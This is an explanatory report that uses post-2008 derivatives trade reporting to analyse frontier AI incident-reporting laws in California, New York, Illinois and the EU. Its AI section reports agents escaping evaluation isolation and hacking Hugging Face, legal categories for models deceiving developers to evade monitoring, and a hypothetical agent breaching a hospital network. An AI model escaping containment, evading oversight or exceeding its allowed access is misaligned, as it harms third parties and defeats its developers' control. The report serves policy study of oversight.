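# Lessons from Derivatives Trade Reporting for Mandatory Frontier AI Incident and Deployment Reporting

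## What is derivatives trade reporting, and why was it made compulsory?

Derivatives trade reporting is the legal duty to send the details of derivative contracts to central databases that financial supervisors can consult. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or a company's ability to pay its debts. Some derivatives trade publicly on exchanges, on standard terms. Others, called over-the-counter derivatives, are agreed privately between two parties. Before the 2008 financial crisis, few countries required the parties to report these private contracts. Brazil was an exception, and had run a reporting system since the early 1990s. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, agreed that all over-the-counter derivatives should be reported. Dealers in the United States began reporting at the end of 2012,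 and firms in the European Union in February 2014.

### An interest rate swap in numbers

A swap is a derivative in which two parties exchange streams of payments. In the most common kind, one party pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. US law uses the word more broadly, for most over-the-counter derivatives.

Suppose a regional bank has lent €100 million in fixed-rate mortgages and funds them with deposits whose cost follows market rates. If rates rise, the bank loses money. It therefore agrees to pay a large dealer bank 3 percent a year on €100 million for five years, and the dealer agrees to pay it the market rate on the same sum. Each bank is the other's counterparty. The €100 million, called the notional amount, is used only to calculate the payments and never changes hands. If the market rate is 2 percent one year, the regional bank owes €3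 million and the dealer owes €2 million, so the regional bank pays the €1 million difference. If the market rate is 4 percent, the dealer pays the regional bank €1 million.

If market rates have settled at 4 percent a year later, the regional bank holds a contract that should bring in €1 million a year for four more years, which is worth about €3.6 million at that point. If the dealer failed then, the regional bank would lose roughly that amount, because it would have to pay that much for a new swap on the old terms. The money at risk is a small fraction of the notional amount, but it changes every day, and neither party can know how large it will become. Many parties ask for collateral to cover it.

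The dealer will probably offset its risk by agreeing an opposite swap with a third bank, so that it can use what it receives on one contract to pay what it owes on the other. Most dealers hedge in this way, according to *March to August 2008*, a chapter in the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. A dealer that misses a payment can therefore leave its counterparty unable to pay someone else, and missed payments can spread down a chain of firms, including some that the first party has never heard of.

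### What supervisors could not see in 2008

The US Congress deregulated the market in 2000. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that participants had no duty to report or disclose their contracts and that no agency was responsible for overseeing them. One banking regulator published data on commercial banks' derivatives, but it collected none from the big investment banks or from insurers such as American International Group (AIG), which were also major dealers. In August 2008 Patrick Parkinson, a senior official at the Federal Reserve, wrote to colleagues that they were still "at the early stages of assessing the potential systemic risk" if an investment bank's counterparties all closed out their contracts at once.

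Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. It was then party to 906,000 derivative transactions under 6,120 master agreements, the framework contracts that govern all trades between two parties. Metrick (2019) puts the transactions' estimated notional value at $35 trillion. Many of the firms on the other side of Lehman's over-the-counter trades suffered substantial losses, and the contracts of the large institutions among them took several years to terminate (Fleming and Sarkar, *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*). Officials deciding what to do about Lehman had no central list of these counterparties or of what each stood to lose. Other firms in the market had no such list either, and uncertainty about who has ties to a failed dealer can be enough to stop firms from trading with one another.

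Through a unit in London, AIG had sold large amounts of credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller compensates the buyer if a borrower defaults. These worked much like insurance, but the deregulation barred state insurance regulators from supervising them, and AIG's federal supervisor was weak, according to the commission's findings as reported by Insurance Journal (2011). Warning signs began to appear a year before AIG's rescue, but Federal Reserve officials told the GAO, the audit office of Congress, that they became acutely aware of the company's deteriorating condition only in September 2008.

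One part of the market, credit default swaps, did have a central record when Lehman failed. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, a company that processes trades for the financial industry, kept a database of these swaps and could use it to work out who owed what to whom. Many investors had bought or sold swaps on Lehman itself, and Marketplace's *Lehman settles credit default mess* (2008) described fears after the bankruptcy that as much as $400 billion in swaps would fail with the bank. The database held $72 billion of contracts on Lehman, and once each pair of parties had set off what they owed each other, the sellers had to pay about $5.2 billion, according to Finextra's *DTCC closes out Lehman bankruptcy*. Nobody could make the same calculation for Lehman's interest rate swaps, because global repositories for interest rate and equity derivatives were set up only after the crisis.

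How much the missing data mattered is debatable. In *Policy perspectives on OTC derivatives market infrastructure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Duffie, Li and Lubke do not count over-the-counter derivatives among the central causes of the crisis. They say the market's complexity and opacity made excessive risk-taking easier because regulators could not see clearly how firms used the contracts. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put more weight on the role of opacity once the crisis had begun. In its conclusions, it described a panic worsened by the lack of transparency in large firms' balance sheets and by the tangled connections among those firms.

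Regulators' poor view of the market was partly due to a failure to share information. The Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the investment banks, both had staff inside those banks in the spring of 2008. Each later complained that the other had not shared its analyses for months. They signed an information-sharing agreement only in July, more than three months after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. A database would not have solved this problem unless the law also settled who could see the data.

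### What the G20 agreed

At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, the G20 leaders agreed that by the end of 2012 standardised over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives should be traded on exchanges or electronic platforms, where appropriate, and cleared through central counterparties. A central counterparty stands between buyer and seller and absorbs the loss if one of them fails. Contracts that were not centrally cleared were to carry higher capital requirements. The reporting commitment was unqualified and covered custom-made contracts as well as standardised ones: "OTC derivative contracts should be reported to trade repositories." Clancy recalled in *Data fragmentation hampers oversight* that reporting had looked like the least controversial part of the package and arguably the easiest to achieve.

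A trade repository is a registered company that receives reports on derivatives, checks them and gives supervisors access to them; US law calls it a swap data repository. The leaders left the details to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The Financial Stability Board's *Implementing OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2010) started from the observation that regulators had no practical means of getting a full picture of who was exposed to whom, directly or through others, in a market with a notional value of more than $625 trillion. It named four uses for the reports:

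- assessing risks to the financial system as a whole
- watching markets for abuse and enforcing the rules
- supervising individual firms
- winding up firms that fail

These uses need different things from the same data. An investigator who suspects abuse needs single trades with exact times and prices, and a supervisor of one bank needs all of that bank's contracts, but the first use requires officials to add up positions across many firms and countries. That works only if everyone describes the same contract in the same way, so the board asked for data that authorities could readily aggregate globally. It gave two international standard-setting committees until the end of 2011 to develop minimum requirements and standard formats. National legislators did not wait for these standards. Congress had already required reporting in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the US regulator of most swaps,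 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published its reporting rules in January 2012. The EU adopted its regulation, known as EMIR, later that year.

### The path of one report

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the repositories and coordinates the national supervisors. Its *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) describes how the EU system works today, and the swap between the regional bank and the dealer can illustrate it.

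1. **The trade.** The two banks, both established in the EU, agree the swap on a Monday.
2. **The report.** Each bank must send a report to a trade repository no later than one business day after the trade, so by the end of Tuesday. The report identifies the parties and sets out the terms, including the notional amount, the rates and the dates. A bank may pay someone else to file for it, but it remains legally responsible for what they file.
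3. **Validation.** The repository runs automatic checks and rejects a report that does not pass, for instance because a required field is empty. It also compares the two banks' reports with each other, and they often disagree.
4. **Updates.** If the banks later cut the notional amount to €80 million, or end the swap early, each must report the change by the next business day. They also report the collateral they exchange and the current value of the contract. In the example, a year on, the regional bank should show a gain of about €3.6 million and the dealer a loss of the same size.
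5. **The daily snapshot.** From all these messages the repository works out what is still open at the end of each day and in what state. The result is the trade state report. A separate activity report keeps the full history of each contract.
6. **Access.** The repository passes the data on to the authorities, each of which sees what its mandate covers.

In the last step, authorities get access to the reported data, and how much each one sees depends on its role. ESMA may see every transaction, as may the EU's banking and insurance authorities and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system as a whole. A national supervisor sees the contracts of the firms and markets it supervises. Central banks see positions in their own currency and trades that involve government debt, and the EU's energy regulator sees only data on energy and emission allowance derivatives.

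The fourth step separates trade reporting from most other duties to notify an authority. When the swap is first reported, it is worth nothing to either bank, because both agreed to terms they thought fair. The danger arises later, as rates move. A supervisor with only the first report would know that the swap existed but not whether it had become dangerous.

### One report or two

US rules are single-sided, which means that one report covers each trade. If a dealer trades with a customer, the dealer reports, unless the trade takes place on an electronic platform, in which case the CFTC requires the platform to report. The SEC, which regulates the smaller market in swaps on individual securities, requires one of the counterparties to report a platform trade that does not go through a central counterparty. The CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data Reporting*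 (2026) asks whether the two regimes should have the same rule on this point. A report to the CFTC can contain up to 128 data elements. US law also requires the agencies to make prices and other transaction details public. Dealers began reporting interest rate and credit swaps at the end of 2012, and other products and smaller firms followed in the first months of 2013.

EU rules require dual-sided reporting, meaning that both counterparties must report the same trade. The duty began on 12 February 2014 for all types of derivative at once, and it also covers exchange-traded derivatives.

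Single-sided reporting costs less and puts the work on dealers, who have the systems for it, but there is no second report to check the dealer's against. When both parties report, an error by one shows up as a disagreement between the reports, and a trade that one party forgot to report still appears in the other's. However, two-sided reporting doubles the number of filings, requires reports from many firms for which derivatives are a sideline, and produces a large number of disagreements that someone has to resolve.

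On an average day in 2025, the EU's daily snapshot held about 35 million records, and the repositories took in about 53 million new or updated reports, according to ESMA. ESMA told a public webinar in June 2026 that the total for the year was 13.8 billion events from 184,000 reporting counterparties. There are fewer separate contracts than records, because a trade between two EU firms should appear twice.

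### The promise

Supervisors now use these reports for many purposes, but governments justified the cost of the system mainly on the grounds that mandatory reporting would enable the authorities to assess the build-up of vulnerabilities in the financial system, as the Financial Stability Board (2010) put it in a progress report on the G20's reforms. With such reports in 2008, supervisors would have had a list of Lehman's counterparties in the summer, while there was still time to plan, and would have seen AIG's one-sided sales of protection well before the company needed a rescue. Trade reporting should therefore be judged by whether it lets supervisors spot dangerous positions before they cause a crisis. By that standard it began badly, because the CFTC could not use the early US data.

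Laws in California and the European Union now require the companies that train the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. The reason is similar to the one behind derivatives reporting, that risks may be building up inside private firms where officials cannot see them. The AI rules are about as old as the derivatives rules were when regulators received the first unusable reports, and policymakers can still change what companies must report.

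## What must frontier AI developers report, to whom and in what form?

From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will join California and the European Union in requiring frontier AI developers to report serious incidents. The three state laws share most of their wording and cover only rare events: a catastrophe, a death or injury that follows from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way. The EU rules cover a wider range of harm and require more detail. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

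### Which companies and which incidents

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the state can fine only the large ones for failing to do so (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

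The law's term for a reportable event is a critical safety incident. Any of these four qualifies:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
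- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. On a strict reading, a model's theft of $900 million from bank accounts would fall below the threshold if nobody was hurt.

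Only the deception category can cover a near miss. The other three all require harm that has already happened.

The definition had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Most of them ran on an unreleased internal model, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*.

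The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and those did not trigger the law either (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The state's conclusion suggests how it reads the definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out two of the categories. The hack looks like a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, one of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk, so the state probably takes the second category to require harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The deception category comes closer to applying, because the agents escaped their containment. But it requires both deception aimed at the developer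 and evidence that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and the developer judges first whether both are present.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The change would cover an event like the Hugging Face hack without lowering the threshold for other kinds of harm.

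SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has its own, broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage. An employee whose job is to prevent such thefts can therefore have whistleblower protection even though the company would have no duty to report the theft.

### What a report to California contains

SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to include four items:

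1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. "a short and plain statement" describing it
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The statute does not require the developer to name the model or its version, count the people affected, list the safeguards in place or explain the cause. A developer may include all of this in the plain statement, but two developers could describe similar incidents in ways that nobody can compare. The CFTC splits a swap report into up to 128 elements. Researchers have proposed templates for AI incidents that are much fuller than the statute's requirements.

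The developer must file within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That warning need not go to the office that collects the reports. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. By contrast, the parties to an EU derivative must report each change to the contract by the next business day.

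The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially. The office must review reports from developers and can choose whether to review those from the public.

The public cannot obtain the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The office and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 1 January 2027 the office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies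 train models above the threshold, so the office may struggle to describe an incident in much detail without revealing which company was involved.

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

### Reports due when nothing has gone wrong

Derivatives rules require a report on every contract, not only on those that cause losses. The closest AI equivalent would be a deployment report, in which developers would tell officials which model is in use, where, by whom and under what safeguards, whether or not anything has gone wrong. SB 53 does not require one, but it requires two documents that contain some of the same information.

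Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version. The report must include the developer's web address and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its published safety framework. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why.

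The transparency report describes a model on the day of its release. The developer does not have to state how many people use the model, what they use it for or how either changes over the following months. The report is like the first report of a swap without the later valuations.

Compliance with SB 53 is already in dispute. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that this may have violated the law.

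SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that never leaves the company. Instead, every three months, each large developer must send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells the office in writing. The law does not prescribe fields for the summary or require the developer to list its internal models and describe what each one does, so an official who reads two consecutive summaries may be unable to tell whether they concern the same model.

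### What New York and Illinois change

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This version replaced an earlier text and brought New York's rules much closer to California's. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same thresholds as California's law, and has the same four categories of critical safety incident and the same four items on the reporting form. It applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

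New York requires a report within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. The 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. The law does not define that word, so a developer could argue that it discovers an incident only when its internal investigation ends. New York's wording makes that argument much harder.

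Reports in New York go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The governor announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

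To register, a large developer files a statement listing its business names, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts, and renews it every two years or when something material changes. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The statement does not have to identify any of the developer's models.

New York can add to its reporting requirements without a new law. The RAISE Act allows DIGIT to write rules and to consider further reporting requirements, including for information that emerges after an incident. DIGIT could, for example, require a model identifier or a standard list of causes. SB 53 has no comparable clause for Cal OES.

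Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its main duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The incident section has no later start date. Under the official text, published by the Illinois General Assembly as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must report an incident to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it has occurred.

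The Illinois text is inconsistent about what a report must contain. The state's form must include the same four items as California's, but the sentence that sets out the developer's duty lists only three of them, omitting internal use.

Illinois goes further than the other states by requiring large developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, but the law does not specify which one. If each company picks its own, computers will be able to read every file but not compare them. Derivatives regulators had the same problem with early swap reports.

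Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. It must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departure from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

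The audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the law does not clearly require an auditor to check whether the company reported every incident it found. The auditor would still examine the company's procedures for identifying incidents, because these belong in its framework.

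### The European Union's two duties

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for the makers of powerful models and another for the makers of products in sensitive fields. Both concern serious incidents. Under the Act, an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, is serious if it causes at least one of these outcomes, even indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
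- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to require a report, even if no one lost control of the model. Indirect causes also count, so a developer may have to report harm that a customer caused by misusing its model.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold, and it has no revenue test. A provider must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission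 has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

"Without undue delay" could mean almost anything, so the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show compliance, sets specific deadlines. They run from the moment the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| Type of harm | First report due |
|---|---|
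| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports should give the model, the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the company's response and the root cause, as far as the company knows them. The Commission published a template in November 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused to sign, so it has to meet the legal duty but hasn't committed to these deadlines.

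Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or sorts emergency patients. They must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, normally within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. These were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

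Once both duties apply, the company that trained a model and the company that built a product on it could both have to report the same accident. This resembles the EU's dual-sided reporting of derivatives. But the AI Act does not provide a common reference number for the two reports, so officials would have to work out that they concern the same accident.

### The regimes side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 |
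|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| **Who reports** | Developers above 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Providers of high-risk systems |
| **Trigger** | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident | Serious incident |
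| **First report due** | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 2 to 15 days |
| **Contents** | Date, reasons, short statement, internal use | Same | Same on the form; internal use missing from the duty | Under the code: model, harm, chain of events, response, cause | Details of the incident; an incomplete first report is allowed |
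| **Recipient** | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |
| **Public access to reports** | Exempt from records law | Exempt | Exempt | Confidential | Confidential |
| **First annual summary** | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 | None in Article 55 | None in Article 73 |
| **Maximum fine for not reporting** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Set by national law |

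### One event under each law

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco sells a model in the United States and the EU, and the model is above both compute thresholds. On Friday 26 February 2027, one of the company's engineers is using an agent based on the model to test software when the agent escapes the test environment and breaks into a hospital network in Lyon. The hospital diverts ambulances and a patient dies. The company learns all of this at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March.

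If the agent is still inside the network and more patients are in danger, the state laws require the company to warn an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. It must then report to New York and to both Illinois offices by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. The EU report would be due on Saturday 6 March under the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, or on Wednesday 3 March if the company judges the disruption to the hospital serious and irreversible. The report to California is due on Tuesday 16 March. Article 73 does not apply, because the agent is not a high-risk system.

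The state reports would classify the event as loss of control causing death, a phrase that none of the three laws defines. In California and New York the company would also mark it as internal use. The EU report would classify the event by the harm done (a death and a cybersecurity breach), name the model and trace the chain of events. Someone later counting "loss of control" incidents would find this one in the American reports but perhaps not in the European one.

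The accounts could also differ because the company writes them at different times. On Thursday it might blame a faulty network setting, and by 16 March it might have found that the agent had exploited an unknown software flaw. California would get the better explanation, but New York and Illinois would get it only if the company chose to amend its earlier reports or California shared its copy. Narayan proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share such reports with other states.

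Small changes to the facts would change which laws apply. If a criminal customer had directed the same attack, the developer would probably have nothing to report in the United States, because the model would have been under its user's control and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. The EU would still require a report, because the model had at least indirectly led to a death. If the agent had broken in on its own but nobody had been hurt, the event would closely resemble the Hugging Face hack, which California did not count.

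### What has been filed so far

No incident report filed under any of these laws appears to have become public, but the laws keep the reports confidential, so some may exist. The first official indication of whether any have been filed should be California's annual summary, which the law requires from 1 January 2027. The summary may have no incidents to describe because so few events meet the definition.

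California's incident-reporting law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, but the state's attorney general has used other powers to pursue the company. The office subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). In November 2026 it sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

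Federal action could still change the system. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order did not itself cancel any of them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states could also accept a federal reporting regime as equivalent to their own, though Illinois would require that regime to include independent audits. In New York, companies that complied through the federal regime would still have to send DIGIT copies of their federal incident reports. California and Illinois have no such requirement, so their offices could stop receiving reports.

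## Why could US regulators not use the first swap data?

In March 2013, less than three months after US dealers began reporting their swaps, CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia told an industry conference that the agency could not use the reports. He said staff could not even find the "London Whale" in the data (O'Malia 2013, *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*).

The London Whale was the nickname of a JPMorgan trader in London, and came to mean the position in credit derivatives that the trader's unit built up in early 2012. Much of it was in index contracts, which work like credit default swaps on a list of companies. The position was so large that the bank could not exit without moving prices against itself. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion.

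Bloomberg reported on JPMorgan's trades on 5 April 2012. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, then asked for more information, according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Misled Investors, Dodged Regulators, Senate Report Says*. The portfolio lost $415 million on 10 April, the first trading day after the news. Trade reporting was meant to warn supervisors earlier.

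The Whale's trades should have been easy to find, because by 2013 staff knew which bank had held the position, roughly when, and in which products. The trades also belonged in the data, since a June 2012 CFTC rule required firms to report swaps made before reporting began. If staff could not find such a famous position, they had little hope of finding one that nobody had noticed. O'Malia did not explain how they had searched, so some of the trades may have been missing from the data altogether.

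A year later, O'Malia (2014) said in *Disruptive Data* that the agency still struggled to measure the risks that the most important firms were taking in derivatives.

### A choice not to set a format

O'Malia's main explanation was that the CFTC had told firms what to report but not "which language to use". More than 70 dealers each reported in the format of their own internal systems. Two dealers could both describe a swap correctly and still produce records that a computer could not compare.

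O'Malia blamed a rush to write the rules, but the CFTC had considered a common format and decided against it. In its *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2012), the CFTC discussed a suggestion from a group of energy firms that repositories develop and use a single standard, which the firms expected to reduce costs and errors. The CFTC replied that some companies would have to change their systems, that a fixed standard could become outdated, and that repositories might compete by offering flexibility. Existing repositories had also assured the agency that they could accept many formats and convert them into one "without undue difficulty, delay, or cost".

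The approach depended on that assurance. The rule required repositories to send data to the CFTC in a format the agency accepted, so successful conversion would have spared CFTC staff from dealing with 70 formats. But a repository can convert an entry only if it knows what the dealer meant by it, and the CFTC had left many meanings open. For instance, the agency used "execution" throughout the rule but did not define it until a later rewrite, *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2020). One of the original fields asked for "any other term(s) of the trade" that the parties had matched or affirmed, which left repositories and dealers to decide what belonged there.

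Some of the gaps were basic. In 2016 the chairman of the congressional subcommittee that oversees the CFTC complained that there was still no defined way to record a date (House Committee on Agriculture, *Hearing to Review the G20 Swap Data Reporting Goals*, 2016). At the same hearing, Tara Kruse of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, compared the situation to regulators asking every car dealer to report the size of each car it sold. Some would give the weight, others the length, the number of seats or the horsepower.

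### A thousand fields, many of them empty

O'Malia counted more than a thousand required fields for each swap, and many arrived empty. Without further rules, an empty field might mean that the question did not apply to that swap, that the dealer did not know the answer, or that someone forgot to fill it in.

None of the CFTC's programs could load the data without crashing. O'Malia blamed the number of fields, since the agency was receiving only thousands of swaps a day. That explanation seems incomplete, because five thousand swaps with a thousand fields each would make five million entries, which an ordinary database can handle. The agency's software and inconsistent files probably contributed too, and O'Malia also called for much better technology.

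The number of messages was far larger than the number of swaps. O'Malia reported that by March 2014 one repository estimated it was handling 60 million messages a week. Some of these messages repeated earlier ones. For any swap, the CFTC's final rule let firms either report each later change as it happened or send a daily snapshot of the full terms. The snapshots filled the repositories with duplicates that often contained nothing new, according to a commissioner's statement that the CFTC (2020) published with its revised rules.

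The industry argued that the CFTC was asking for too much. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which ran one of the repositories, urged the agency in a comment letter to fix its most important existing fields before adding new ones, and to consider whether it needed fewer. Kruse told the House Committee on Agriculture that knowing whether a swap followed New York or London business days would not help anyone reduce risk. Both organisations had an interest in cheaper reporting. But O'Malia, who wanted the data for surveillance, also said the CFTC did not need all of it.

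### Four repositories, searched by hand

The CFTC had no database of its own that covered all swaps. Four repositories held the records. According to O'Malia, staff had to manually open each repository's web portal, enter search terms, request a report and scroll through 200 or more columns for each swap.

The CFTC did publish a weekly summary of the market. Each public feed covered only one repository, as the agency explained on its website in early 2013, so combining them took two economists working full time. The summary gave market totals, which are much easier to produce than a list of the firms in danger.

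The CFTC had tried to keep the data together by requiring firms to send everything about a swap to the same repository. This did not work well for swaps that went to a central counterparty, which replaces the original contract with two new ones, one with each party. John Rogers, the CFTC's chief information officer, told the House Committee on Agriculture that the new swaps might go to a different repository from the original, and that there might be no record that the original had ended. A $100 million swap could then look like $300 million of open contracts instead of the correct $200 million.

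The repositories also applied different checks, so the same faulty report might pass at one and fail at another. Rogers said that some firms left required fields blank and that repositories did not believe they had the authority to reject incomplete reports.

Standardised records had made the work much easier in 2008, when DTCC calculated what sellers of credit default swaps on Lehman would owe. Marisol Collazo, who ran DTCC's US repository, told the same hearing that this took "a very long, painful day" and was possible because the company held those contracts in a highly standard form. DTCC also used the records to manage the contracts after the trade, which probably gave firms a stronger reason to keep the records correct than a regulatory filing would. DTCC's repository later supplied part of the data in which CFTC staff could not find the Whale, so the company's technical skill probably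 does not explain why the 2008 calculation succeeded and the later search failed.

### Adding up three swaps

An invented example shows how much damage small differences can do. Suppose that three dealers each agree a five-year swap with a different customer in April 2013. All three dealers will pay a fixed rate and receive three-month dollar Libor, then the standard market rate. All three swaps end on 3 April 2018. The dealers report them as follows:

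| | Dealer A | Dealer B | Dealer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notional amount reported** | 250,000,000 | -400 | 150,000 |
| **Unit the dealer uses** | Dollars | Millions of dollars | Thousands of dollars |
| **What a minus sign means** | Dealer receives fixed | Dealer pays fixed | Dealer receives fixed |
| **End date reported** | 03/04/2018 | 04/03/2018 | 2018-04-03 |
| **Name of the market rate** | USD-LIBOR-BBA 3M | US0003M | Libor 3 months, dollar |
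| **True position** | Pays fixed on $250 million | Pays fixed on $400 million | Pays fixed on $150 million |

The CFTC wants to know the three dealers' combined exposure. A program that adds the reported amounts gets 250,149,600, or about $250 million. The true figure is $800 million, so this total is about 69 percent too low.

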